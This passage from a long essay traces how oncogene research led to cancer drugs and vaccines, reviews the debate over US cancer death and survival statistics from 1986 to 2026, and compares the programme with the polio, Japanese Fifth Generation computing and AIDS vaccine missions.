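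Virologists had found one of the genes, abl, in a virus that causes leukaemia in mice. In the early 1980s researchers discovered that the human version normally sits on chromosome 9, where the break occurs. The exchange joins it to a gene called BCR on chromosome 22. By 1985 researchers had established that leukaemia cells use the joined genes to make a single protein, BCR-ABL. Like Src, it attaches phosphate to tyrosine. Healthy cells keep ABL's activity low, but BCR-ABL is always active. In 1990 researchers gave mice the BCR-ABL gene and some developed a similar leukaemia, which was strong evidence that the protein causes the disease.

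A kinase takes its phosphate from ATP, a molecule that fits into a pocket in the enzyme. A drug that occupied the pocket would stop BCR-ABL, but human cells have about 500 kinases, and a drug that blocked all of them would be poisonous. Chemists at the Swiss company Ciba-Geigy, which became part of Novartis in 1996, started with a compound that blocked a different kinase and modified it until it blocked ABL and only a few others. Working with the company, Brian Druker of Oregon Health & Science University reported in 1996 that this compound, later named imatinib, killed cells containing BCR-ABL and left most normal cells alive.

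Druker and his colleagues gave imatinib to the first patients in June 1998. Interferon, then a standard treatment, had failed in all of them. Blood counts returned to normal in 53 of the 54 patients who took at least 300 milligrams a day. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the drug, sold as Gleevec, in May 2001.

A larger trial compared imatinib with a combination of interferon and another drug in 1,106 newly diagnosed patients. After 18 months, doctors could no longer find the Philadelphia chromosome in the bone marrow of an estimated 76 per cent of the imatinib group, compared with 15 per cent of the other group. About 83 per cent of the imatinib group were alive after ten years. Most patients in the other group switched to imatinib, so the trial cannot show how many would have lived that long without it.

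Imatinib worked so well partly because the early stage of this leukaemia depends heavily on one altered protein. Even so, some patients relapse because new mutations change the pocket so that the drug no longer fits. Other cancer genes have been much harder to target with drugs. Ras holds GTP extremely tightly and seemed to have no other pocket for a drug. The FDA approved the first drug against a mutant Ras protein, sotorasib, in 2021, 39 years after researchers found a Ras mutation in human cancer. MYC, the protein made by another gene first found in a chicken virus, helps drive most human cancers, but Vogt notes that there is still no approved drug that blocks it directly.

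### Antibodies, a vaccine and immune drugs

Trastuzumab, sold as Herceptin, came from similar research. A virus that causes a blood cancer in chickens carries a gene called erbB, an altered version of the gene for a growth-signal receptor. In the early 1980s researchers found a related gene in a chemically induced rat tumour, and then its human counterpart, HER2. In 1987 Dennis Slamon and his colleagues found extra copies of HER2 in about 30 per cent of 189 breast cancers. Trastuzumab is an antibody that can reach the HER2 protein because the protein sits on the outside of the cell. In a trial of 469 women with advanced disease, adding trastuzumab to chemotherapy raised median survival from 20 to 25 months. The FDA approved the drug in 1998.

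The vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV) came closest to the National Cancer Institute's 1964 plan to find a cancer virus and make a vaccine against it, although HPV is not a retrovirus and the cancer was cervical cancer rather than leukaemia. *Viral oncogenesis in cancer* credits the German virologist Harald zur Hausen with suggesting in 1976 that HPV caused cervical cancer. His group reported finding one type, HPV16, in cervical tumours in 1983. In the early 1990s, scientists in Australia and at the National Cancer Institute found that the virus's outer protein assembles itself into empty shells, which provoke immunity but cannot cause infection. The FDA approved the first vaccine in 2006. In a trial of about 12,000 young women, the main analysis covered those who had received every dose and had not already been infected. In this group, one vaccinated woman developed a serious precancerous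 growth caused by either of the two main cancer-causing types, compared with 42 women who had received a placebo.

Immune checkpoint drugs came mostly from research on how the body controls its defences. T cells, which kill infected or abnormal cells, carry proteins that act as brakes. French researchers identified one of these, CTLA-4, in 1987. James Allison and his colleagues in California reported in 1996 that an antibody blocking CTLA-4 enabled mice to reject tumours. The FDA approved the first such drug, ipilimumab, in 2011. In a trial of 676 patients with advanced melanoma, those who received it lived a median of about ten months, compared with just over six for those given only an experimental vaccine. Tasuku Honjo's group in Japan discovered a second brake, PD-1, in 1992, and the FDA approved drugs against it in 2014.

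| Treatment | Starting discovery | First US approval | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imatinib | Philadelphia chromosome, 1960 | 2001 | 41 |
| Trastuzumab | Extra HER2 copies in breast cancer, 1987 | 1998 | 11 |
| HPV vaccine | HPV16 in cervical cancer, 1983 | 2006 | 23 |
| Ipilimumab | CTLA-4, 1987 | 2011 | 24 |
| PD-1 drugs | PD-1, 1992 | 2014 | 22 |

These intervals depend on the starting point. Imatinib took 41 years from the discovery of the chromosome but only about 16 from the identification of the BCR-ABL protein. None of these treatments could have met the 1976 deadline, whichever starting point one chooses.

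### The case for crediting the cancer programme

The search for cancer viruses cost more than $6.5 billion in 2017 dollars over 15 years, according to an MIT News report on Robin Scheffler's history of the programme. Scheffler told the Cancer History Project that, without the National Cancer Institute, researchers would probably have taken much longer to connect retroviruses with cancer genes. In *State planning, cancer vaccine infrastructure, and the origins of the oncogene theory*, Scheffler and Aviles (2022) argue that the programme contributed directly to the theory that overturned its own assumption that viruses caused cancer.

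The src experiment partly supports them. Huebner was a leading figure in the virus programme, so the idea Bishop was testing came from inside it. Baker stresses that the programme's contractors also supplied laboratories with standard materials that companies did not yet sell in adequate quantity or quality. He also quotes James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, who in 1982 described the programme's supposed failure as an "unfair public misconception".

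Former officials made similar claims in the Cancer History Project's *The Impact of the National Cancer Act* (1991), a collection of statements for the law's 20th anniversary. Frank Rauscher, who had helped plan the virus programme, thought identifying oncogenes might be among its most important legacies. Vincent DeVita, a later director, said that at one point in the 1980s the institute had about a quarter of the NIH budget but supported half of the molecular biology research in the United States. All these men had reason to defend the programme, but they also knew what research it had funded.

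The AIDS epidemic gave the programme's defenders another argument. In *Reflections on Some of the Exceptional Features of HTLV-1 and HTLV-1 Research*, Robert Gallo recalls that the reverse transcriptase test behind his discovery of HTLV-1 was about a thousand times more sensitive than an electron microscope. When French researchers discovered HIV in 1983, one of their main clues was reverse transcriptase activity in a patient's cells. Retrovirus research also suggested the enzyme as a drug target. Suramin, which blocks it, had disappointed as a cancer treatment but became the first drug doctors tried against HIV, according to *On the Verge of the 3000th Publication*.

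David Korn, a former chairman of the institute's advisory board, used this history to argue against targeted funding, because money for AIDS had not produced these advances. But some of the work he praised had received money targeted at developing a cancer vaccine. The AIDS example is therefore good evidence that research can be useful outside its original purpose, but weaker evidence that governments should not fund research for a specific purpose.

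### The case for curiosity, and the limits of funding records

Bishop, by contrast, called the modern picture of the cancer cell an "unexcelled vindication for fundamental research" and said that nobody can judge in advance how useful sound scholarship will be. He had switched from poliovirus to chicken viruses because he was curious about how the chicken viruses multiplied, and he and Varmus thought little about cancer at first. Temin published his hypothesis in the year the virus programme began. Opponents of central planning were already citing reverse transcriptase in the debates over the National Cancer Act, according to an abstract for the ISHPSSB (2013) conference on the history and philosophy of biology.

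More than one laboratory made several of these discoveries. Two found reverse transcriptase at the same time, and three found the human ras gene. If any one of these laboratories had closed, its discovery would probably have been delayed by only a few months. The programme may still have been necessary, because all of the competing laboratories could have depended on materials or training it paid for.

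Funding records can settle only part of the dispute. Both laureates thanked NIH and the American Cancer Society, which shows that public and charitable money supported them, but not whether the NIH money came from the cancer institute or another institute. Contracts also do not always show what scientists were doing. In *Steve Oroszlan*, a former contractor remembering a colleague says that Huebner generously supported their work even when it seemed to fall outside his direct interests. A project that looks planned in the accounts may have been driven by curiosity, and a scientist with a grant may have relied on a virus that a contractor supplied.

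DeVita's figures show that the cancer institute was a major supporter of molecular biology. It is impossible to know what would have happened without the money, and the figures do not show how much of this work other institutes would have funded if Congress had given them the increase instead.

The larger budgets under the Act began in fiscal 1972, after the discovery of reverse transcriptase and of Vogt's shortened viruses, so the Act contributed to neither. The older virus programme might deserve some credit, since it had supplied Baltimore with resources. Baker dates the discovery of oncogenes to 1969, but that was the year of Huebner and Todaro's hypothesis, and the evidence that normal cells contain such genes came in 1976. The Act more plausibly contributed to the work that followed, when the institute had far more money for grants as well as contracts. The Cancer Letter's *Cancer reflects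 on progress* summarises an assessment by Otis Brawley and Paul Goldberg, who found that the Act increased support for research proposed by scientists themselves and so won over medical school deans who had opposed it. The cancer mission therefore paid for much of the curiosity-driven research that critics wanted to protect.

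## Whether the cancer programme worked, judged by deaths and survival

The cancer programme paid for much of the research that explained how a cell becomes malignant, but its supporters had promised the public fewer deaths. In *Progress Against Cancer?*, Bailar and Smith (1986) examined the years 1950 to 1982 and concluded that "we are losing the war against cancer", which started an argument about which numbers to trust.

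### The verdict of 1986

The available measures seemed to conflict:

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer deaths | 278,562 (1962) | 433,795 (1982) | +56% |
| Deaths per 100,000 people | 151 (1962) | 189 (1982) | +25% |
| Age-adjusted death rate | 170 (1962) | 185 (1982) | +9% |
| Age-adjusted rate of new cases | 368 (1973) | 399 (1981) | +8% |
| Five-year relative survival | 46.8% (1973) | 49.2% (1978) | +5% |

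Relative survival compares patients' survival with that of similar people in the general population. If after five years 60 per cent of patients and 80 per cent of similar people are alive, relative survival is 75 per cent.

Bailar and Smith thought the age-adjusted death rate for all cancers combined was the best single measure. This rate is an average of the death rates in each age group, weighted by the age mix of a fixed "standard" population, so a growing or ageing population can't push it up. Counting all cancers together also stops people from choosing the ones that suit their case.

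Lung cancer accounted for the whole increase. Without it, the death rate had fallen by 13 per cent since 1950 instead of rising by 8 per cent. But deaths from stomach and cervical cancer had been falling for reasons that had little to do with better treatment. When Bailar and Smith left out all three diseases, the rate hardly changed, from 130.1 in 1950 to 128.9 in 1980. They acknowledged striking successes in patients under 30, who made up only 1 or 2 per cent of cancer deaths. Overall, they judged 35 years of work, most of it on treatment, to be "a qualified failure" and wanted to move money into prevention.

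### How earlier diagnosis can lengthen survival without postponing death

Survival had improved, but Bailar and Smith did not trust it as a measure because it depends on when doctors diagnose the cancer. Suppose a man has a lung tumour that will kill him at 70. If doctors diagnose it at 67, when he starts to cough blood, he survives three years after the diagnosis. If a scan finds it at 63 and treatment does not help, he still dies at 70, but he survives seven years after the diagnosis and counts as a five-year survivor. The extra four years are called lead time. If every patient were like him, scanning would raise five-year survival from zero to 100 per cent without postponing any deaths.

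Screening can also find growths that would never have caused any harm. If 1,000 people have dangerous tumours and 400 of them are alive five years later, the survival rate is 40 per cent. If screening also finds harmless growths in another 500 people, all of whom are alive after five years, the survival rate rises to 900 out of 1,500, or 60 per cent, even though the same 600 people have died.

Screening can raise survival rates and case counts without much change in the number of deaths. In trials of lung cancer screening, doctors found more tumours in the screened group, found them earlier and recorded much better survival, but the number of deaths barely changed. In 1974, many more women went for breast cancer screening after the wives of the president and vice-president disclosed that they had the disease. Recorded cases jumped for a year, with no matching change in deaths.

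### The institute's reply

Peter Greenwald, who ran the National Cancer Institute's prevention division, answered that death rates are slow to reflect progress. According to The Cancer Letter's *DCPC Board Approves New CCOP RFA* (1986), he said that 18 per cent of the breast cancer deaths in 1982 were in patients diagnosed before 1972. In about 1976, researchers had first reported good results from giving drugs after breast surgery, and many community doctors took years to adopt the treatment. Greenwald considered survival the earlier indicator. In childhood cancers, testicular cancer and several others, survival in clinical trials had improved before death rates fell.

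His argument was strongest for clinical trials, in which researchers compare similar patients diagnosed in similar ways. It was weaker for national survival figures, which reflect both better treatment and changes in diagnosis.

Other critics objected to combining all ages. Deborah del Junco and John Annegers of the University of Texas wrote to the journal that between 1950 and 1980 cancer death rates had fallen in every age group under 50 and risen in every older group. When lung, stomach and cervical cancer were excluded, rates had fallen in every group under 65. They suspected that other smoking-related cancers and more accurate death certificates explained part of the rise among older people.

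The institute's director, Vincent DeVita, and David Korn wrote that the article took a "unidimensional approach" to a complex programme. But Lewis Kuller, a member of the institute's own advisory board on prevention, thought Bailar was right. James Holland, the cancer specialist who had served on the Senate's panel in 1970, told reporters that many cures had not yet shown up in the statistics, and that Bailar would have another paper to write when they did.

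### The peak of 1991

*Cancer Undefeated* (Bailar and Heather Gornik, 1997) found that the age-adjusted death rate from cancer rose from 189.6 per 100,000 in 1970 to 203.0 in 1991, then fell to 200.9 by 1994. Bailar and Gornik expected the fall to continue, mainly because fewer people were smoking, but they saw little reason to change Bailar's 1986 verdict. Death rates from the main childhood cancers had halved since the 1970s, entirely because of better treatment, but only 1,699 of the 529,904 Americans who died of cancer in 1993 were under 15.

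The National Cancer Institute (1997) had put the recent decline at 2.6 per cent, compared with Bailar and Gornik's 1 per cent. The choice of standard population probably explains part of the gap. Bailar and Gornik used the population of 1990, while government officials had recently presented figures based on the younger populations of 1940 and 1970. Suppose the death rate falls from 50 to 40 among people under 55 and rises from 800 to 900 among older people. If 80 per cent of the standard population is under 55, the adjusted rate rises by 6 per cent, from 200 to 212. If 90 per cent is under 55, it rises by less than 1 per cent, from 125 to 126. So readers can't safely compare death rates from different publications without checking which standard each one uses.

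For breast cancer, Holland and Greenwald were right that benefits were on their way, although the benefits took more than a decade to become obvious. Between 1970 and 1993 the death rate fell by almost a quarter among women under 55 but rose by about 10 per cent among older women, so Bailar and Gornik saw almost no overall change. The overall rate had in fact peaked in 1989. *Cancer statistics, 2026* (Siegel, Kratzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that it was 44 per cent lower by 2023 and cites an estimate that treatment accounts for three-quarters of the improvement.

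Bailar's budget proposals had a weaker basis than his statistics. He suggested giving two-thirds of the institute's money to prevention, but when The Cancer Letter asked how he arrived at the figure, he called it a "rubber number".

### The figures in 2026

The cancer death rate has fallen every year or nearly every year since Bailar and Gornik wrote. Fortune (2016) reported American Cancer Society figures of 215 deaths per 100,000 people in 1991 and 166 in 2012. By 2023 the rate was 34 per cent below its 1991 peak, or about 142. The society still expects 626,140 Americans to die of cancer in 2026, far more than in 1982, because the population is larger and older.

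Siegel and colleagues, who work for the society, estimate that the decline had averted 4.8 million deaths by 2023, about two-thirds of them among men. For each year, they calculated how many people would have died if the death rate in every age group had stayed at its peak level, and subtracted the number who did die. This measures progress from the worst year on record, when the rate was so high partly because of smoking, so some of the averted deaths reflect the reversal of an earlier rise.

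Comparing death rates with their 1970 level, rather than their peak, is a better test of whether the programme worked, and it shows a smaller improvement. Jemal, Ward and Thun (2010), in *Declining Death Rates Reflect Progress against Cancer*, found that by 2006 the rate for men was 21 per cent below its peak but only 11 per cent below its 1970 level. For women, the figures were 12 and 6 per cent respectively. In Bailar and Gornik's data, the 1991 rate was about 7 per cent higher than the 1970 rate. On that basis, the rate in 2023 was nearly 30 per cent lower than in 1970, when the campaign for the National Cancer Act began.

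Five-year relative survival has risen from 49 to 70 per cent since the mid-1970s:

| Cancer | Diagnosed 1975–77 | Diagnosed 1995–97 | Diagnosed 2015–21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cancers | 49% | 63% | 70% |
| All cancers already in distant organs | 16% | 17% | 35% |
| Breast (women) | 75% | 87% | 92% |
| Prostate | 68% | 97% | 98% |
| Leukaemia | 34% | 48% | 68% |
| Myeloma, a bone-marrow cancer | 25% | 32% | 62% |
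| Lung | 12% | 15% | 28% |
| Pancreas | 3% | 4% | 13% |

Some of these gains are partly illusions of the kind Bailar and Smith described. Survival in prostate cancer rose by 29 percentage points in two decades, as doctors began to use a blood test that detects tumours long before symptoms appear. Yet the death rate did not peak until 1993. Survival in pancreatic cancer has risen recently partly because scans happen to pick up a less dangerous type of tumour. Five-year survival is 72 per cent for that type and 8 per cent for the common one.

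Earlier diagnosis is less likely to explain the improvement among patients whose cancer had already reached distant organs, although better scans may now detect smaller amounts of spread. It also cannot explain most of the improvement in chronic myeloid leukaemia, where survival rose from 22 to 70 per cent after imatinib and similar drugs became available.

### Prevention, screening and treatment

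In the American Cancer Society's *ACS Annual Statistics Report* (2026), Rebecca Siegel attributes the rise in survival largely to research that gave doctors better treatments. Treatment could still have played a small part in the fall in deaths, because prevention can save a great many lives without raising survival. A person who never starts smoking, and so never develops lung cancer, isn't counted in the survival figures.

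Goddard, Feuer and colleagues (2024), in *Estimation of Cancer Deaths Averted From Prevention, Screening, and Treatment Efforts, 1975-2020*, tried to divide the credit for five common cancers:

| Cancer | Deaths averted | Share from prevention or screening | Share from treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | 3,450,000 | 98% | 2% |
| Breast | 1,030,000 | 25% | 75% |
| Colon and rectum | 940,000 | 79% | 21% |
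| Prostate | 360,000 | 56% | 44% |
| Cervix | 160,000 | 100% | negligible |
| All five | 5,940,000 | 80% | 20% |

The estimates come from computer models that simulate the lives of Americans born in successive years. The researchers first ran most of the models as if medical care had not changed since 1975, or since 1990 for prostate cancer. They then added screening and new treatments at the pace doctors adopted them, and compared the number of deaths. For lung cancer, they estimated what would have happened if Americans had gone on smoking as they did before 1964, when the US Surgeon General, the government's chief public health doctor, published a report on the dangers.

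Either screening or treatment would have saved some patients. A mammogram may find a woman's tumour early, for example, when modern drugs would have saved her anyway. The researchers counted such patients under treatment, because they estimated the effect of treatment by itself and credited screening only with the further deaths it prevented. This choice therefore does not explain why treatment's share is so low.

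The selection of cancers matters more. The five studied accounted for only 42 per cent of cancer deaths and excluded leukaemia, lymphoma and the childhood cancers, where drugs have been most successful. The lung cancer model included new treatments only from 2014. But the study also left out some benefits of prevention, including the deaths from other smoking-related cancers that tobacco control prevented and the effects of vaccination against human papillomavirus.

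Lung cancer also dominates the total. Among the other four cancers, treatment accounts for about 1.1 million of the 2.5 million deaths averted, or 46 per cent. The four-fifths share credited to prevention and screening across all five cancers therefore mostly reflects reduced smoking.

### Whether the programme began too soon

Researchers established that smoking causes lung cancer by comparing smokers with non-smokers, without knowing which genes the smoke damaged. The proportion of American adults who smoke fell from 42 per cent in 1964 to 11 per cent in 2023. Doctors likewise need only recognise abnormal tissue to remove precancerous growths from the cervix or bowel. Preventing most of the deaths averted in Goddard and colleagues' study therefore required none of the cell biology that was missing in 1971. Spiegelman's objection applied to a search for a cure, and would have been a weak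 argument against a national mission to reduce smoking.

The programme that Congress funded was not a campaign against smoking, so it doesn't deserve all the credit for the downturn in lung cancer deaths among white men. Bailar and Smith called the country's anti-smoking campaign "half-hearted", and in 1986 Kuller called the amount the National Institutes of Health spent on the problem "ridiculous". Even a vigorous campaign would have taken decades to show results. Greenwald linked the downturn to a decline in smoking 30 years earlier.

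Prevention was not an easy alternative for other cancers either. Albert Braverman, a cancer doctor in Brooklyn, replied to Bailar and Smith in 1986 by asking how many cancers besides lung cancer anyone knew how to prevent. He wanted the money to go to basic research. Bailar and Gornik conceded in 1997 that researchers had not yet worked out how to prevent most cancers. The American Cancer Society's *Cancer Facts & Figures 2026* (2026) estimates that at least 40 per cent of new cases are potentially avoidable, nearly half of them due to smoking.

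The success of treatment varied by disease. Breast cancer drugs saved many lives, and doctors had found several of the most useful ones by trial, before anyone understood the genes involved. For patients whose cancer had spread to distant organs, five-year survival hardly changed for 20 years, going from 16 per cent in the mid-1970s to 17 per cent in the mid-1990s. It then doubled to 35 per cent, as drugs based on cancer genes and on the immune system were reaching patients. Siegel and colleagues cite an estimate that better survival at each stage of disease prevented nearly 174,000 deaths between 2010 and 2019.

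This timing is good evidence for Spiegelman's view that a cure for the common advanced cancers was out of reach in 1971. But the later drugs depended on research from the intervening years, some of which the programme had funded, so the timing doesn't show that the government should have waited to spend the money.

### Missed targets and later moonshots

The cancer death rate was still rising in 1976, the target date for conquering the disease, and peaked 15 years later. In the mid-1980s the National Cancer Institute set another target, to cut the age-adjusted death rate by up to half by 2000. Halving it would have required a fall of about 4.5 per cent a year for 15 years. Greenwald called the goal "achievable" if the country made the effort, while Bailar and Smith thought it unrealistic.

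This plan failed even though it relied on known causes such as tobacco, and so had a sounder scientific basis than the promise of a cure. Kaluzny and O'Brien (2020) report in *How vision and leadership shaped the U.S. National Cancer Institute's 50-year journey* that the institute's efforts to carry it out were too small to have a major effect on smoking. Bailar noted in *Treating Cancer as a Public Health Problem* (Issues in Science and Technology) that the death rate fell by less than 1 per cent a year during the 1990s.

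Politicians have since worded their goals more carefully. The Cancer Moonshot of 2016 took its name from the Apollo programme, but Francis Boscoe points out that its stated goal was to speed up a decade's worth of progress, not to cure cancer. It is hard to show that such a goal has been missed, because nobody knows how much progress the decade would otherwise have brought.

President Joe Biden later promised to "end cancer as we know it". When the National Cancer Institute publicised the slogan in 2021, The Cancer Letter collected interpretations from leaders in the field. One hoped to make cancer a manageable disease like diabetes, another wanted every patient to become a long-term survivor, and a third emphasised access to screening. There was evidence for the emphasis on access. Otis Brawley and Paul Goldberg cited an estimate that 132,000 of the roughly 600,000 Americans who die of cancer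 each year would not die if everyone had the advantages of college graduates, including their access to prevention and care. Farber had argued much the same in 1971, when he said that existing knowledge was going unused.

The revived Moonshot also has a measurable target of halving the age-adjusted death rate in 25 years, by 2047. This requires an average fall of 2.7 per cent a year. Between 2014 and 2023 the rate fell by 1.5 per cent a year, and at that pace it would be only about 31 per cent lower after 25 years. Wider use of existing methods could make up some of the difference. For example, screening heavy smokers with low-dose scans reduces their odds of dying from lung cancer by 16 to 24 per cent, but only 18 per cent of eligible Americans had a scan in 2022.

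## Five other missions: polio, AIDS, Alzheimer's disease, Japanese computing and COVID-19

Like the cancer programme, several other missions began before their scientists knew everything they needed to, and some succeeded anyway. This section compares what their leaders promised and by when, what researchers already knew, which missing discovery decided the outcome, and what the work left behind.

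### The polio vaccine, 1938–1955

President Franklin Roosevelt, who had lost the use of his legs in 1921, founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938. Millions of Americans gave the charity small sums, often a dime. It paid for patients' care and for research towards a vaccine, but did not commit to a date for producing one.

Scientists had known since 1908 that a virus caused polio, but they could grow it only in the nervous tissue of susceptible animals, usually monkeys, according to the American Association of Immunologists. This tissue was a poor source for a vaccine because each monkey yielded little virus, and injected nervous tissue can provoke the immune system into attacking the recipient's brain. Albert Sabin and Peter Olitsky had tried and failed to grow the virus in other tissues in 1936, probably because their strain had adapted to monkeys' brains over many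 years.

John Enders, Thomas Weller and Frederick Robbins solved the problem at the Children's Hospital in Boston. Enders, Robbins and Weller (1954) recalled in *The cultivation of the poliomyelitis viruses in tissue culture* that in 1948 they had "no immediate intention" of working on polio. They had been growing mumps virus in tissue from chick embryos. Most researchers moved a virus to fresh tissue every three or four days, but the Boston group kept the same tissue and changed only the fluid. The tissue stayed alive for 30 days or more, which gave slow-growing viruses time to multiply. They then prepared cultures of human embryonic skin and muscle, hoping to grow the chickenpox virus.

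A strain of poliovirus happened to be in their storage cabinet, so they tried that as well. They had some reason to expect a result, because patients' faeces contained more virus than the nervous system seemed likely to produce. The virus multiplied, and fluid from the third round of cultures paralysed monkeys. The virus also killed the cultured cells, so researchers could now detect it under a microscope within three to five days, instead of injecting monkeys.

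The group published its first results in January 1949. In 1953 Jonas Salk reported trials of a vaccine made from killed virus. A year later the charity sponsored a field trial whose organisers kept records on 1.8 million children. About 440,000 of them received three injections of the vaccine and 210,000 received a placebo. In April 1955 the organisers announced that the vaccine was 80 to 90 per cent effective against paralytic polio.

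According to Sciworthy, a science news site, the charity had funded the 1949 study, so it paid for the decisive discovery without having asked for it. It also organised work it could specify in advance. From 1948 to 1951, university laboratories used thousands of monkeys to sort strains of the virus by type, and found only three types. Salk needed that result because a vaccine against one type does not reliably protect against the others.

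The culture method was also useful for studying other viruses. Enders used it to isolate the measles virus, and Weller used it to grow the chickenpox virus. Wallace Rowe and Robert Huebner, who both later worked in the cancer virus programme, used it to find new viruses of the nose and throat.

### Japan's Fifth Generation computers, 1982–1992

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started a ten-year project to build a new kind of computer. A central institute, ICOT, did the work with staff from the country's electronics companies. ICOT's *Aim of the Project* identifies logical inference from stored knowledge as the main function of future computers and sets the goal of a working prototype by the project's end. Early plans were more ambitious and described machines that would understand speech and translate between languages.

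ICOT chose logic programming, in which the programmer writes facts and rules, rather than the steps the computer must carry out, and the computer works out what follows from them. For example, given the facts "Anna is Ben's parent" and "Ben is Clara's parent", and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can work out that Anna is Clara's grandparent. A harder question may require millions of such deductions, many of which do not depend on one another, so ICOT planned to divide them among many processors working at once.

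The theory behind this was sound, and engineers could measure progress in inferences per second. But nobody had shown that faster inference would lead to intelligent behaviour outside small demonstrations.

*A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the cost at 54 billion yen, or about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers. They built parallel inference machines. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992), the German computer scientist Wolfgang Bibel praised the "enormous gains" from parallelism, though he was a sympathetic judge because he specialized in automated reasoning. *Logic/Constraint Programming and Concurrency* (Ueda, 2018) describes the technical goal as a systematic set of methods for parallel inference, and by that standard the project largely succeeded.

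Other work overtook the Japanese computing project, partly because ordinary processors improved very quickly. If their speed doubles every two years, it rises 32-fold in ten, and a small institute building special machines cannot easily keep pace. From April 1993, engineers in the follow-on project adapted ICOT's programming language to run on standard computers, according to KubeDojo's *The Japanese Threat*.

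The more serious problem was getting knowledge into the machine. Someone had to write the rules, and everyday knowledge has endless exceptions. A rule that birds can fly needs another for penguins and another for injured birds. Researchers eventually got much further by training neural networks on large amounts of data. The training method that made this practical became widely known only in 1986, four years into the project, and its greatest successes came only later, with far more data and computing power. The project therefore needed a discovery that faster inference did not provide, which was a way for computers to learn what nobody had written down.

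ICOT gave its software away and closed in March 1995. It left behind trained engineers and research on programming many processors at once, but few people adopted its machines.

### The AIDS vaccine, 1984 onward

On 23 April 1984 Margaret Heckler, the US health secretary, announced that government scientists had found the probable cause of AIDS. According to the text of her statement, circulated by McGinnis (1984), she hoped to have a vaccine "ready for testing in about two years". An official note issued the same day, *Background on AIDS Virus* (1984), says more firmly that a vaccine "should be ready" for clinical testing within that time. In an interview quoted by National History Day, Heckler later said that she had taken the figure from Robert Gallo and that it was "totally incorrect".

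Taken literally, the forecast was nearly right, because American researchers began testing an HIV vaccine on volunteers in 1987. But the public wanted a vaccine that worked, and researchers have still not produced one.

#### Why HIV defeats the usual approach

In 1984 AIDS researchers had isolated HIV, could grow it in quantity and had a blood test for it. Polio researchers had little more in 1949, but they had a great advantage because most people who catch polio recover and become immune. A polio vaccine only has to produce the same immune response without the illness. People almost never clear HIV on their own, so vaccine designers had no natural immunity to copy.

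HIV also changes extremely fast. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical immunogenicity assessment of HIV/AIDS vaccines*, estimate that an untreated patient produces ten billion virus particles a day, and the enzyme that copies the virus's genes makes frequent mistakes. The virus has about 10,000 letters of genetic code, and each can change into three others, so about 30,000 single errors are possible. If one particle in ten carried a single new error, each possible error would appear more than 30,000 times a day on average. An antibody that blocks the current virus may therefore not recognise later variants.

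The immune system responds first to the parts of HIV that change most, and sugars cover much of the rest. aidsmap's *Scientists are developing on-target HIV vaccines to avoid unhelpful immune responses* (2026) compares the changeable parts to decoys, because antibodies against them work on few other strains.

A vaccine also has to act quickly, because HIV inserts its genes into the chromosomes of long-lived cells, where it can lie dormant. Even with effective drugs, it takes about 44 months for half of these cells to disappear. A patient with a million of them would need 20 halvings, or 73 years, to get down to one.

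#### The trials

Early designers followed the successful hepatitis B vaccine and injected a protein from the virus's surface. Others tried to train T cells to kill infected cells, or combined the two approaches. Efficacy is the percentage by which a vaccine reduces infections compared with a placebo. Yu and colleagues list these results:

| Trial | Years | Main approach | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
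| VAX004 | 1998–2003 | Surface protein | 6% |
| VAX003 | 1998–2003 | Surface protein | 0% |
| STEP | 2004–2007 | T cells | None |
| RV144 | 2003–2009 | Canarypox virus, then surface protein | 31% |
| HVTN 505 | 2009–2013 | DNA, then a cold virus | None |
| HVTN 702 | 2016–2020 | RV144's method, adapted for southern Africa | 0% |
| Imbokodo | 2017–2021 | "Mosaic" proteins from many strains | 14% |
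| Mosaico | 2019–2023 | "Mosaic" proteins from many strains | 0% |

Only RV144's result was too large to be easily explained by chance, and only just. Among about 16,400 people in Thailand, 51 became infected in the vaccine group and 74 in the placebo group. Efficacy could plausibly have been anywhere from 1 to 52 per cent. Janes, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *A Population-Based HIV Vaccine Efficacy Trial Design* that protection was about 60 per cent early on but faded over 12 months. In STEP, the vaccine appeared to raise the risk of infection for some men.

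Animal tests did not predict these failures. According to *HIV Vaccine Development at a Crossroads*, the mosaic vaccine had protected 67 per cent of macaques against a related virus. For many years researchers did not know which immune response a vaccine needed to produce, so they had to test their guesses in trials with thousands of people.

#### The position in 2026

Researchers now have a much better idea of what they need. A few infected people develop broadly neutralising antibodies, which block many strains by attaching to parts of the virus that it cannot easily change. In trials that ended in 2021, infusions of one such antibody did not significantly reduce infections overall. They were 75 per cent effective against the strains the antibody could block, but these made up about 30 per cent of those in circulation.

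The difficulty is getting the body to make these antibodies before infection. They usually take years to develop after infection, as the virus mutates and the antibodies change in response. Vaccine designers are trying to imitate that process in stages. The first injection activates the rare immune cells that could eventually produce a broad antibody. Later injections contain different versions of the virus's surface protein, and at each stage the cells whose antibodies bind best multiply most.

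*攻坚40余年，HIV疫苗研发终见曙光* (张, 2026) reports that several teams produced broadly neutralising antibodies in monkeys with this method in 2026. Some monkeys reached antibody levels that had protected animals in earlier studies. In small human trials, nearly everyone who received the first injection made early forms of the antibodies, and boosters improved them. No vaccine has yet produced the mature antibodies in people, and some experimental schedules involve injecting more than ten different proteins. Janes and colleagues expect the next large efficacy trial to be at least five years away.

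#### Why the drugs succeeded

Drug developers had far more success against the same virus. The FDA approved AZT in 1987, and from 1996 combinations of drugs turned a fatal infection into a chronic one. A drug only has to block something the virus needs, rather than produce an effective immune response. One such target was reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that cancer researchers had already studied for more than a decade. Doctors could also measure the virus in a patient's blood and see within weeks whether a treatment worked. Resistance was a problem, but combining drugs made it much less likely, as it had in childhood leukaemia.

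Drugs can now prevent infection too. In a trial published in 2024, none of the 2,134 young African women who received twice-yearly injections of lenacapavir caught HIV. Brunet (2026) reports in *Global Health Watch* that more than 50,000 people in nine countries in sub-Saharan Africa had used the drug by June 2026, and that the first generic supplies reached Zambia in November. But about 1.2 million people became infected in 2025, and nearly 9 million of the 41 million people with HIV were not receiving treatment.

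Lenacapavir also makes a vaccine harder to test, because fewer people become infected in a trial whose participants can use the drug. Janes and colleagues calculate that a trial in young women would need about 10,000 participants to detect 60 per cent efficacy, if 1.5 per cent of the placebo group became infected each year.

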